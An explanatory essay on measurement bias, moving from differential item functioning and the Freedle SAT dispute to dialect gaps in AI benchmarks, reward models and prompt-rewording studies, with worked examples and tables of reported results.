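Developers can check a test item for differential item functioning (DIF) without using grades, by comparing how a group's members do on it with how other people who do equally well on the whole test do. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, distinguish DIF from "impact", the raw difference between two groups' success rates on an item.

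In the *standardisation* method, the researcher sorts test-takers into bands by their total score and compares the groups within each band:

DIF = Σ wₛ (Fₛ − Rₛ)

Here s is a score band. Fₛ is the percentage of the *focal group*, the group that may be at a disadvantage, in that band who answer the item correctly, and Rₛ is the same percentage for the *reference group*. The weight wₛ is the share of the focal group in the band, and Σ means the sum over all bands. Weighting by the focal group gives the average difference that its members face.

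Suppose that every 50 members of each group divide as follows on one item.

| | Focal group | Reference group |
|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 40 people, 50% correct | 10 people, 55% correct |
| High scorers | 10 people, 80% correct | 40 people, 85% correct |
| Everyone | 56% correct | 79% correct |

The raw gap is 23 percentage points, which looks alarming. But most of the focal group are low scorers, and low scorers in both groups find the item hard. Within each band the gap is only 5 points:

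DIF = 0.8 × (50 − 55) + 0.2 × (80 − 85) = −5

The other 18 points arise because the groups have different proportions of high and low scorers. They tell us nothing about this particular item.

Even the 5 points count as bias only if the extra difficulty comes from something the test isn't meant to measure. Somebody has to judge whether it does, as with the item about kilometres and metres.

ETS, which develops the SAT, has screened its items for differential item functioning (DIF) since the late 1980s. It uses the Mantel–Haenszel procedure to find suspicious items and standardisation to describe them. *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?* (Dorans, 2010) reports the results of comparing African American and white test-takers on the 468 verbal items in six editions from 1999. ETS put 452 items in the category with the least DIF, 15 in the middle category and one in the category that its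 developers try to avoid. African American students did better on that item than white students with the same total score.

### The dispute over easy words

Freedle, a researcher at ETS, started the best-known argument about these methods with *Correcting the SAT's Ethnic and Social-Class Bias* (2003). He argued that, among students with the same total score, easy verbal items put Black students at a disadvantage to white students, while hard verbal items slightly favoured Black students. He reasoned that people absorb common words from the culture around them, so students who grow up among white people are more likely to learn the meanings the test expects, whereas rare words are more often learned through study. Bourdieu and Passeron would probably have expected the reverse, since they thought educated families passed on scholarly language.

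Freedle wanted colleges to receive a second score for minority students, estimated only from the harder half of the test. He expected this "revised SAT" to raise some individuals' verbal scores by 200 to 300 points and to close about a third of the average gap with white students. Freedle also argued that white students from low-income families would benefit.

Freedle's colleagues at ETS objected to his arithmetic. To calculate a success rate, he had divided the number of correct answers by the number of students who attempted the item, leaving out those who skipped it or ran out of time. In a made-up example from Dorans, 40% of a group answer a late item correctly and half the group never reach it, so Freedle's method gives a success rate of 80%. If 40% of another group answer correctly but everyone attempts the item, that group's rate is 40%. When Dorans recalculated the results with everyone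 included, the large differences on the hard half of the test mostly disappeared. Dorans and Zeller (2004), in *Examining Freedle's Claims About Bias and His Proposed Solution*, also ran DIF analyses of the old SAT editions that Freedle had studied, and the results did not agree with his.

Another weakness of the revised score is that very hard items distinguish poorly between all but the strongest students, which is part of why the gap between groups shrinks on them. Dorans compares a test of only hard items to a high-jump contest with the bar at eight feet. School athletes and their classmates would all fail, so their results would be the same even though their abilities differ. For African American students, scores on the hard half of the test had a reliability of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for the easy half (on a scale where 1 means no random error).

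In *Unfair Treatment?*, Santelices and Wilson (2010) repeated Freedle's analysis on more recent tests, addressed some of the technical criticisms, and agreed with him that verbal items worked differently for African American and white students. They studied Californian students who had taken the SAT in 1994 or 1999, and correlated each item's DIF with the share of all test-takers who got it right. A negative correlation means that Black students did relatively better on the hard items, as Freedle had said. The strongest one they found was −0.41. Inside Higher Ed reported that they found no such problem in mathematics. The College Board accused them of presenting inconsistent results as established fact.

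Dorans made that accusation more specific in a reply. The same items had produced a correlation of −0.41 in one sample and −0.14 in another, which took the test sections in a different order. Neither sample had more than about 900 African American students. Dorans therefore used the national data for the 1999 test, which covered about 228,000 white and 29,000 African American students, and reported a correlation of −0.18. For the 1994 test, the correlation was −0.02.

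Dorans's correction goes a little too far. He got −0.18 by measuring an item's difficulty from African American students' answers alone, whereas Santelices and Wilson had used everyone's answers. On their measure, his own results for the 1999 test give −0.29. The pattern was weaker in the full data than in their most striking sample, but it was still there. Dorans accepts that it exists, and researchers at ETS had documented it as early as 1989, but he disputes its size and meaning. The item that most disadvantaged African American students in the 1999 test had a DIF of −9 points, and it would take ten items with a DIF of −10 to lower a group's average score by one mark.

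Guessing could produce the same pattern without any cultural difference. Santelices and Wilson report that both the College Board and the statistician Howard Wainer gave this explanation. Their reasoning is roughly that total scores contain some luck, so Black and white students with the same total may still differ slightly in average ability, as in the earlier example of the 1200 scores. This small difference shows on easy items. On very hard items most people are guessing, and a guess is equally likely to be right whoever makes it. Because the groups have the same totals, the group that does worse on the easy items has to do better on the hard ones. Freedle's claim that poor white students would also gain from his revised score fits this explanation as well as it fits his own.

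Five years later Santelices and Wilson tested the revised score, calculating it with the corrections ETS had recommended for 2,234 African American and 3,922 Hispanic students in groups where they had observed Freedle's pattern. The average verbal score rose from 382.5 to 407 for the African American students and from 471.6 to 484 for the Hispanic students. Students with very low scores gained most, which did little for their chances at a selective college. Freedle had used 600 as a score that would interest such colleges. Even when Santelices and Wilson counted the higher of each student's two scores, the number of African American students at that level rose only from 79 to 86.

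Some of the gain may also have come from the way they calculated the new score. From white students' results, they worked out which total score usually went with each score on the hard items, then gave that total to minority students with the same hard-item score. Totals predicted this way lie closer to the white students' average than real totals do, so low scorers would have tended to move up even if the hard items had favoured nobody.

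If the hard half of the test measured minority students' ability more accurately, the revised score should have predicted their college grades better. For first-year grades at the University of California, the share of variation the model explained fell slightly, from 9.8% to 9.3% for African American students and from 16.2% to 15.9% for Hispanic students. Overprediction for African American students rose slightly, from 0.098 to 0.114 grade points. The first of these comparisons included only 78 African American students, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. Still, Santelices and Wilson found the benefits minimal and recommended studying the cause of the pattern rather than adding a second score. They had defended Freedle's diagnosis for years, which makes their rejection of his remedy more convincing.

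### What if every item has the same bias?

Both sides in this dispute matched students by their total scores on the SAT, the test whose fairness was in question. The method is circular because it judges each item by the sum of all the items. It can show that an item differs from the rest, but not that the rest are fair.

If the wording of a 100-item test lowers African American English speakers' chance of answering each item correctly by five percentage points, a student who should have got 70 gets 65. The differential item functioning (DIF) procedure compares her with speakers of standard English who also got 65, and they do as well as she does on each item. It therefore finds zero DIF on every item, even though the wording lowered her score by five marks.

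Uneven bias can also mislead the test's developers. Suppose the wording affects only some items but still lowers her total score by five marks. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the people she is compared with would do five points worse than her on every item if the wording were fair.

| Items with biased wording | Loss on each | DIF of the biased items | DIF of the fair items |
|---|---|---|---|
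| 100 | 5 points | 0 | none left |
| 20 | 25 points | −20 | +5 |
| 80 | 6.25 points | −1.25 | +5 |

Screening works in the second row because the biased items stand out. In the last row the fair items stand out instead, so a developer who removed the items with the largest DIF would discard the only 20 fair items.

The average DIF across the 1999 verbal test was zero, but that isn't evidence that the test was fair, because matching students on their total score brings the average close to zero in any case. Dorans doesn't claim that it is, and looks at how far individual items depart from zero. Freedle's argument has the same limitation. If Black students do relatively badly on easy items and relatively well on hard ones, the easy items may understate their ability or the hard ones may overstate it. Freedle couldn't tell which from DIF alone, so he had to bring in a theory about how people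 learn words.

Dorans himself considers DIF the wrong tool for deciding whether colleges use scores fairly, and recommends checking the scores against college grades. That avoids the circularity only if the grades are free of the same bias. Another way to avoid it is to change the wording but keep the task, as Terry and colleagues did with the verb endings in their arithmetic problems. They compared the same children on both wordings, so they didn't need to match children by total score. But this method can only test conventions that researchers already suspect.

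## What does an AI benchmark select, and where does the comparison with schools fail?

An examination helps select pupils for the next stage of schooling, whereas a benchmark helps people decide which AI model to improve, buy or release. The school mechanism could carry over in four steps: benchmark authors write items in their own conventions, developers tune their models to score well on those items, companies buy the models with the best scores, and the public has to use whatever the companies bought. People who write like the benchmark's authors would then get a model that suits them, although nobody set out to favour them.

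### What a four-point lead can cost

This example reuses the invented models A and B but lowers A's score in African American English (AAE) from 70% to 66%. A still answers 90% of the items correctly in standard English, while B answers 86% correctly in standard English and 84% in AAE. A buyer who sees only the standard English results picks A. Compared with choosing B, this raises accuracy by four percentage points for users who write in standard English and lowers it by 18 points for those who write in AAE.

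Adding AAE items to the benchmark may not change the choice. Suppose its authors test both varieties and weight the two scores by how many users write in each. If p is the share of users who write in AAE, the averages are

A = 90 − 24p

B = 86 − 2p

and A stays ahead until p reaches 4/22, or about 18%.

| Share of users who write in AAE | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0 | 86.0 |
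| 10% | 87.6 | 85.8 |
| 18% | 85.7 | 85.6 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 85.4 |

More generally, if the majority's model scores g points higher for the majority and l points lower for the minority, it has the higher weighted average as long as the minority's share of users is below g / (g + l). When the minority is 10% of users, A gives 876 correct answers per thousand questions and B gives 858. That is a reasonable basis for choosing A, though B would score higher under other ways of combining the scores.

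### Who writes the items?

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the 231 benchmarks that eleven leading developers highlighted when they announced new models in 2025. Of the people who wrote those benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% at universities. For new benchmarks from that year that Western developers highlighted, the industry share was 64.5%. Branford and Kraft report that the popular benchmarks in one analysis came mostly from elite Western institutions, and that their documentation often left unclear who had labelled the data. These findings are only indirect evidence about conventions, because we can't tell how people write from where they work.

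Some benchmark conventions come from school exams. According to *Measuring what Matters*, 38.2% of the benchmarks it reviewed took at least some items from human examinations or other existing material, and 42.6% reused items from earlier benchmarks. One popular source is the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that people can work with on paper, and benchmarks that reuse its questions keep this limit, so a good score doesn't show how well a model would handle larger numbers.

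Letting the public write a benchmark's prompts changes whose habits count, but doesn't make those habits representative. On the website LMArena, visitors type a prompt, compare the answers of two models and vote for one. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 of these votes from 2025 and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming. Visitors asked 205 times how often the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The models' ranking varied with the kind of prompt, so a novelist who relied on the overall ranking would partly be following the preferences of programmers.

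### How does a convention get into the model?

Developers put a lot of effort into benchmark scores. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Branford and Kraft report a suspicion that developers choose training examples that closely resemble items in SWE-Bench, a benchmark of programming tasks. They also quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks.

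Some ways of raising a score mislead buyers without changing the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines an undisclosed policy at LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, that let developers test several private variants of a model and selectively retract results. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) shows that a rank on this kind of leaderboard also depends on which rivals are present. Adding ten copies of the most favourable rival lifted one model from 19th place to 4th, although other models with similar ranks moved much less. Training on items that resemble the benchmark's does change the model, and presumably improves it most on questions that share the benchmark's wording and layout.

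More direct evidence about dialect comes from chatbot training. Developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a *reward model* to predict which answer people would prefer. They use its scores to train the chatbot. If the reward model gives lower scores to a dialect, every chatbot trained with it could pick up the same tendency.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on items from RewardBench, a benchmark for comparing such models. Each item contains a prompt with a better and a worse answer, and the reward model is correct if it scores the better one higher. A dialect-detection program found few features of AAE in the benchmark's text, which was close to the English of white Americans. The researchers used two other programs to rewrite 1,843 items in AAE, one by changing the grammar and the other by respelling words to match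 their pronunciation.

All 17 reward models were less accurate on the rewritten items, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, one reward model correctly gave a refusal the higher score. In the AAE version, which lacked the possessive -s and the verb "is", it gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN. Another reward model favoured a sympathetic reply to someone who wanted to have a sick dog put down, but favoured a bare refusal once the answers were in AAE.

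The reward models also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English even when the prompt was in AAE. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to reply in mainstream English however the user wrote. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend because it concerns which answer is better, not which dialect to use.

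The reward models may have been reacting partly to odd text rather than to AAE, because people who judged the respelling program's output gave it 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written in the two varieties. Six reward models gave the mainstream versions higher scores on average and eleven gave the AAE versions higher scores, mostly by small margins. But these texts were mainly social media posts with no prompts, which reward models don't normally score, and they couldn't be used to repeat the accuracy test because they had no better and worse answers. The evidence for the accuracy loss therefore comes only from machine-made dialect. The researchers also didn't train a chatbot with any of the reward models, so the effect on users is an inference.

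Their results include a real pair like models A and B. On the original items, a reward model called BTRM was correct 82% of the time and one called RM-Mistral-7B 79% of the time. In AAE they scored about 75% and 77%, so their order was reversed. But the best reward model on the original items, at 89%, was also the best in AAE, at about 85%, so a developer who picked it would have chosen well for both groups. A standard English benchmark leads to the wrong choice only when the top models have different strengths, and how often that happens has to be measured.

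### Do buyers follow the scores?

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked on AI in research, business or policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. Researchers often treated a higher score as success in itself, and one said a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People in business and policy wanted more evidence than a score before acting. One software developer had never seen anyone use a benchmark to decide whether to launch a product.

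A low score could end a project, but a high score didn't guarantee that anybody would use the model. The study had only 19 interviewees, some of them recruited through professional contacts, so it doesn't show how common this is. Still, it is some evidence that companies don't simply buy whichever model ranks highest.

Rejecting low scorers is enough to cause the harm, though. Suppose a company considers only models that score above 88 on a standard English benchmark. It rules out B, which scored 86, before trying B with its own customers. However good its later tests are, the company can only use them to choose among the remaining models.

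Companies are increasingly advised to run those later tests. Fortune (2025) recommends trying models on real customer queries, and reports that the software company Salesforce built an internal benchmark for its own tasks. Real queries should contain whatever dialects customers use, but they can still mislead. Mire and colleagues cite interviews in which AAE speakers described switching to mainstream English in advance because it got them better results. The company's records would then contain standard English and a satisfactory answer, but would not show the extra work the speaker had done.

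AI developers also have no single exam to prepare for. Baack and colleagues found that 63.2% of the highlighted benchmarks were each used by only one developer, and that 38.5% appeared in just one announcement. A buyer often can't compare two models on the same test. This weakens the influence of any one benchmark, but not necessarily of a convention that many of them share. For example, a company that switches from one benchmark written in standard English to another is still testing its model in the same dialect.

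Regulators may come to rely on scores more formally than companies do. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to play a significant part in showing that high-risk systems meet the accuracy requirements of the EU's AI Act. The choice of items in an accepted benchmark could then affect whether a model reaches the market.

The last step, from the buyer's choice to the user's screen, is the least studied. The *Andreessen Horowitz Survey on Enterprise AI*, a survey of 100 technology executives, found that more than 80% of their companies were using or testing at least three families of models. In principle, such a company could send messages in AAE to B and the rest to A, so that nobody lost anything. But the survey describes companies matching models to tasks, and a customer-service department that picks one model for its task uses it for all its customers.

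Companies also tend to keep the models they chose earlier. The investment firm a16z reports in *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, its own account of the survey, that many customers stayed with older OpenAI models because they had adopted them early and the models worked well enough. It adds that switching is becoming more expensive. A company that chose A on a narrow benchmark might therefore keep it for some time after a better benchmark had put B ahead.

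None of these studies follows a model from its benchmark scores to its users. Each step has some support, but the evidence is weakest for the steps after the developer has finished the model.

### Whose prompts produce the score?

A score also depends on who tests the model. *Why Benchmarking Is Hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains that evaluators make choices at every stage, including how to word the prompt, and that these choices can change the result. Tuning prompts and settings to get a model's best performance is called *elicitation*.

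The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is an official guide for evaluators who don't work for the developer. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The guide advises evaluators to experiment first on a handful of items, perhaps two to five, and then tune their prompts and settings on roughly 70 to 80% of the items. They should report results only from the rest, which they haven't looked at during tuning. Otherwise they might find a prompt that happens to suit the items in the final test and mistake its success for the model's ability.

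Evaluators do this work because a badly chosen prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a better one. If they try only one prompt, they may conclude that a model lacks an ability when the wording of the instructions caused the failure. That mistake is serious when they are testing whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, because a determined attacker will try more than one wording. Elicitation can also make comparisons between models fairer, since a prompt written for one model may handicap another.

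The result describes what an expert would get with practice questions whose answers are known, time to test different wordings, and control over settings that most people never see. Someone who asks once, in the first words that come to mind, may get much less from the same model. This is like a school letting a teacher reword the questions until a pupil did well, and then telling employers that the pupil would do as well whoever asked.

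The network distinguishes best from typical performance, and advises evaluators who want to measure typical performance to make sure that the results reflect how the model would perform in practice. For a customer-facing application, for example, the test should approximate real use in the format of the prompts, the style of interaction and the complexity of the tasks. The network doesn't specify which customers the evaluator should have in mind. Its advice also excludes studies of whether people do their tasks better with AI than without it, and the interpretation of results. An evaluator could follow the advice carefully and still publish a score that gives little indication of how well the model works for people who write in AAE.

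Ordinary users benefit from some elicitation. A company can choose the model's general instructions and how much reasoning it does, then apply these settings to every conversation. It can't as easily control how a customer words a refund request. If an evaluator tunes both the settings and the wording of the questions but reports only the final score, readers can't tell how much of the improvement ordinary users would get.

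### The critics' case

Branford and Kraft argue that the whole practice of benchmarking is at fault, not just particular tests. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described how ordinary, well-meant conduct can produce injustice without a culprit. They find four of Young's five forms of oppression in AI benchmarking: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness and cultural imperialism. Much of their argument concerns researchers at poorer institutions, who can't afford to compete. But they also call users powerless, because users must trust the rankings and have no say in what the tests reward. Cultural imperialism, in Young's sense, means that one group's outlook becomes the norm for everybody, which is close to what Bourdieu and Passeron called symbolic violence.

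Branford and Kraft argue that training data are expensive to collect and prepare, and that a developer who pays for data from outside the West will see no improvement in scores if the important benchmarks test Western knowledge. This is plausible, but they give no spending figures to support it. Developers also want customers outside the West, which gives them a reason to buy such data whatever the benchmarks test. The strength of that reason depends partly on the size and wealth of the group they hope to serve. A developer with few AAE-speaking customers, for example, may lose little business by choosing A.

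They conclude that the injustice is avoidable because large developers can change how the field tests its models, even though none of them created the system alone. They want evaluation to become more local and tied to particular uses, with affected people taking part. But the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* attributes much of the field's progress to letting developers train however they like while requiring them to compete on the same separate test data. If every community used its own test, nobody could say which of two models was better overall. Adding AAE versions of existing items would avoid that problem, because every model could still answer the same questions.

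*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) compares AI benchmarks with IQ tests. Calling someone intelligent both describes what they can do and praises them for it, so people who disagree about which abilities deserve praise will disagree about what an intelligence test should contain. Some psychologists have tried to avoid this disagreement by defining their subject as *g*, a statistical factor that accounts for people's tendency to do similarly well on many different mental tasks. But somebody still has to choose the tasks, and *g* doesn't help decide what belongs to a narrower ability, which is what most AI benchmarks try to measure.

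Values also affect how researchers check a test. An IQ test has predictive validity if its scores forecast outcomes that people consider important, and people may disagree about which outcomes those are. The dispute about the SAT raised the same problem, because college grades can confirm that the test is fair only if the grades are fair. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li add that a benchmark and the models built for it can reinforce each other. Researchers develop methods that do well on a popular benchmark, and the success of those methods makes the benchmark look like a sensible choice.

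Baack and colleagues examined popular benchmarks of general knowledge and its application, and found that most of the testing was in science, technology and especially mathematics. Calling this "general" expresses a view about which knowledge counts, but the choice doesn't necessarily favour one group of users. Mathematics scores might be a poor guide to how well a model writes a letter of condolence, and be equally poor for speakers of every dialect. The comparison with IQ tests shows that choosing tasks always involves someone's judgement, but we need separate evidence to show who benefits.

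*Measuring what Matters* found that at least 81.3% of the benchmarks it reviewed used exact matching for some of their marking, so a correct answer in an unexpected form could fail. About a fifth required a particular output format, which can be a challenge in itself. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Without these, a buyer comparing A and B might not realise that A's four-point lead on a benchmark of 100 items could easily be luck. Choosing A might then leave AAE speakers eighteen points worse off for no real advantage.

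### What carries over from schools?

A child learns her first way of speaking at home, over years, and then has to learn the school's variety herself. A developer can train one model on many varieties, and every user benefits from the same work. B already does almost as well in AAE as in standard English. Mire and colleagues warn that collecting more data is "not a panacea", because prejudices from earlier training can persist in a model that sounds polite. Even so, the developer can do the adapting that Bourdieu and Passeron's working-class pupils had to do themselves.

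Places at a prestigious college are limited, so one applicant's gain is usually another's loss. Bourdieu and Passeron thought their rational pedagogy was utopian because the families who benefited from the old arrangement controlled the schools. Good answers from a chatbot aren't limited like college places. If a developer improves A's performance in AAE, users who write in standard English don't have to lose anything, so they have no obvious motive to object. The main obstacles are the cost and the risk that the change makes something else worse.

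Models are also much easier to test. A second grader who has just solved the problem about peppers will remember it when she hears it again in another dialect, so Terry and colleagues had to spread their verb endings across different problems. A researcher can give a model the same problem in both dialects in separate conversations, so that the model has no memory of the first version when it answers the second. This avoids the circularity that troubled the SAT researchers. *Measuring what Matters* points out that human examinations rarely ask the same question in several phrasings and recommends that AI benchmarks do so.

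Users don't receive a mark or a diploma from a benchmark. Someone who gets a poor answer from A loses only that answer and can try again elsewhere. More is at stake when A makes decisions about people. If an employer uses A to assess written job applications, an applicant who writes in AAE could miss out on the job without having chosen the model or knowing it was involved.

Nobody uses a leaderboard to rank the people who type the prompts. At school, misrecognition means mistaking a pupil's background for talent, and the pupil may come to make the same mistake. With a benchmark, buyers mistake a model's good performance in standard English for a general ability to answer questions. A's score of 66 in AAE doesn't measure how clever AAE speakers are. In interviews that Mire and colleagues cite, AAE speakers described frustration and a sense of exclusion, which is different from accepting the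 system's standard as a fair judgement of themselves. Bourdieu's explanation of why people come to accept their place therefore has no clear equivalent here, and there is no good evidence that benchmarks pass advantage from parents to children.

The theory's account of how standards are set does apply to benchmarks. Lareau and Weininger located cultural capital in a group's capacity to impose standards that favour it, and benchmark authors have some of that capacity, whether or not they notice. Like Bourdieu's independent examiners, they can treat every model alike and still favour people who write as they do. An advantage built into every item is hard to detect from the test alone, whether the test is a benchmark or the SAT.

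Self-elimination, which at school meant giving up before an examiner could fail the child, has a milder form among AI users. An AAE speaker who gets poor answers can stop using the system or learn to write to it in standard English. Either way, her own way of writing disappears from the records that the company might use to choose its next model.

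## How much does performance change when the same request is worded differently?

The invented model A lost 24 percentage points when its questions were in African American English (AAE). In a large comparison of six dialects, real models lost less than six points on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, and sometimes lost nothing. They can lose much more when they have to act on a request. One AI agent completed 52% of its test conversations with the benchmark's original wording, but 30% when the user hinted at the request instead of stating it.

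### Six dialects and three older models

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* covers African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian, Singaporean and Southern English. The researchers tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini, small models that newer ones have long outperformed. They used BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google), SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU (questions on 57 subjects, from accounting to religion).

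A program called Multi-VALUE rewrote the questions by applying grammar rules from a database linguists compiled. For example, it turns "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". The answer options stayed in standard English.

Singaporean English generally lowered accuracy the most. On BoolQ, accuracy fell by 4.8 points for Gemma, 5.6 for Mistral and 3.1 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 3.6, 2.8 and 1.9 points in AAE. On SciQ, every model stayed above 90% accuracy in every dialect, and none lost more than 2.6 points.

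The paper's summary gives a much larger figure, a reduction of up to 20%, from a second calculation that includes only the questions a model had first answered correctly in standard English. The researchers preferred this calculation because it picks out questions that the model can answer in one dialect but not in another. The two calculations can give opposite results. When the MMLU questions were in AAE, Gemma's accuracy rose by 0.1 points on all the rewritten questions but fell by 15.6 points on the ones it had first answered correctly.

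Both figures are right. The published percentages imply that Gemma lost about 594 correct answers and gained about 610 when the questions changed to AAE. The second calculation counts only the losses.

### How guessing can look like a dialect effect

A model that guesses will lose some of its correct answers between any two attempts, even if nobody changes the questions. Suppose a model knows the answers to 12% of the items in a test with four options each, and guesses the rest. Its score will be

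0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34

or 34%, which is what Gemma scored on MMLU. Now suppose it takes the same test again and makes fresh guesses. It still knows its 12%. It had also guessed 22% of the items correctly, but it will guess only a quarter of those correctly again, which is 5.5% of the test. The share of its correct answers that it repeats is

(0.12 + 0.055) / 0.34 = 0.51

Someone who looked only at the items the model first answered correctly would report a fall from 100% to 51%, even though its overall score would still be 34%.

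Gemma did better than this, repeating 84.4% of its correct answers. Its guesses were evidently not independent, presumably because a model often picks the same option again when a question has barely changed. We therefore can't tell from this example how much of the 15.6-point fall was due to AAE. To find out, the researchers would have needed a *reference paraphrase*, a plain rewrite in standard English that shows how many answers change after any rewording.

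Gemma's overall result doesn't prove that AAE was harmless either, because a dialect effect is hard to detect when a model mostly guesses. If Gemma could answer only 12% of the questions without guessing, and AAE made it guess on a tenth of those, its score would fall by just 0.9 points.

The first calculation has a different fault, because its rows cover different sets of questions. The standard English row covers all 11,672 MMLU questions that Multi-VALUE could process. The Chicano English row covers only the 6,772 that the rules for that dialect changed. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.5% on the first set and 65.4% on the second, an apparent loss of 6.1 points. But it answered only 4,506 of those 6,772 questions (66.5%) correctly in standard English, according to the paper's counts. Its score on the same questions therefore fell by 1.1 points. The other five points arose because the questions that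 the rules changed were harder to begin with.

| Model, dialect and benchmark | Rewritten questions compared with the full standard set | Same questions in both dialects | Only questions first answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Chicano English, MMLU | −6.1 | −1.1 | −4.8 |
| Gemma 2B, AAE, MMLU | +0.1 | +0.1 | −15.6 |
| Mistral 7B, Singaporean English, BoolQ | −5.6 | −5.6 | −11.8 |

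The middle column of figures measures the change in accuracy most fairly. Mistral's 5.6-point loss remains because the rules changed nearly every BoolQ question.

### Which grammar rules cause the loss?

The researchers also applied the rules one at a time. Three stood out, partly because each occurs in several dialects. Replacing "there" with "it", as in "is it a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid", lowered scores by 3.1 points on the questions where the rule applied. Using "y'all" for "you" lowered them by 1.3 points, and dropping "is" or "are" before a noun phrase lowered them by 1.0. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "no" when asked whether you can drive with a beer in Texas, but answered "yes" when the question used "y'all" instead of "you".

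According to the paper, each of the three rules accounts for at least 45% of the loss on the questions where it applies, and for 64 to 85% in the American dialects. These shares are probably too high because they again include only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so any rewording would have caused some of the loss. The first change to a question may also change most of the answers that were close to changing, which leaves fewer for the other rules to affect.

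Small losses can still build up when several features occur together, as they do in real dialects. Three common features of Singaporean English each lowered the score by 0.3 to 0.5 points on their own. Together they lowered it by 2.0 points, more than the 1.2-point sum of their separate effects.

Somewhat newer small models have shown larger gaps on other tasks. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on GLUE, a set of English-understanding tasks, and on VALUE, a version of GLUE in AAE. Qwen3-8B scored 68.4% on GLUE and 56.1% on VALUE, Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.9% and 43.2%, and Gemma-3-4B scored 62.8% and 52.8%.

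Painter and colleagues then trained the models on 18 varieties of English, and afterwards on general instruction-following. Qwen's VALUE score rose to 65.6%, while its GLUE score fell to 64.0%. Gemma's gap shrank from 10.0 points to 7.1, but only because its VALUE score fell by nine points and its GLUE score fell further. The smaller gap therefore did not benefit AAE speakers.

### What happens when a user hints or asks formally?

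*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) studied AI systems that answer questions about email or carry out tasks with software tools. It used newer models than the dialect studies above and, unlike them, included plain rewrites as a control.

The first test consists of 400 questions from EnronQA, a benchmark built on a real email archive. A search program finds five emails, and the model answers from those. The second, ToolTalk, contains 50 conversations in which the model has to use the right tools at each turn. The third consists of 90 email tasks from WorkBench, and the model passes a task only if it leaves the simulated workplace in exactly the right state.

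An AI model rewrote each request in ten styles. An indirect version of "When does the call start?" might be "I can't work out from the email when the call starts", and a formal version might begin "Could you please confirm". Multi-VALUE produced versions in four other varieties of English. Automatic checks rejected rewrites that lost a number or asked for something different. Two of the researchers also independently judged whether 120 rewrites kept the original meaning, and they agreed on every one.

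The table shows the changes for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, the main model in the study. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Rewrite | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Score with original wording* | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Long and rambling | −3.0* | −4.7 | −1.9 |
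| Stressed or angry | +0.5 | −8.7 | −8.5* |
| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | −9.3* | −4.1 |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Singaporean English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Control: direct | +0.3 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Control: short | 0.0 | −9.0* | +4.1 |
| Control: calm | −0.5 | +1.3 | −1.9 |
| Control: grammatical | 0.0 | −4.8 | −2.6 |

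The model did worse on all three tests when requests were indirect. Formal wording made little difference when the model answered questions about emails, but it performed much worse with formal requests when it had to act. Casual wording had no significant effect on any of the tests.

A control that only shortened the request lowered the ToolTalk score by 9.0 points, about as much as Singaporean English did. Indirect requests lowered it by more than twice as much, so ordinary rewording can't explain that loss. With 42 comparisons in the table, we should expect about two significant results by chance. The results for ungrammatical requests on ToolTalk and Singaporean English on WorkBench only just reached significance, so they are the most likely to be due to chance.

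The controls on EnronQA also address the problem that guessing caused for Gemma. Chen and colleagues divided the questions into four groups by complexity and counted how many correct answers became wrong after each kind of rewrite. Dialect did more harm than rewording alone: between 2.9 and 5.4% of correct answers became wrong after dialect rewrites, depending on the group, compared with 0 to 1.7% after plain rewrites. The harm was greatest for questions that required several steps of reasoning or asked for two things at once.

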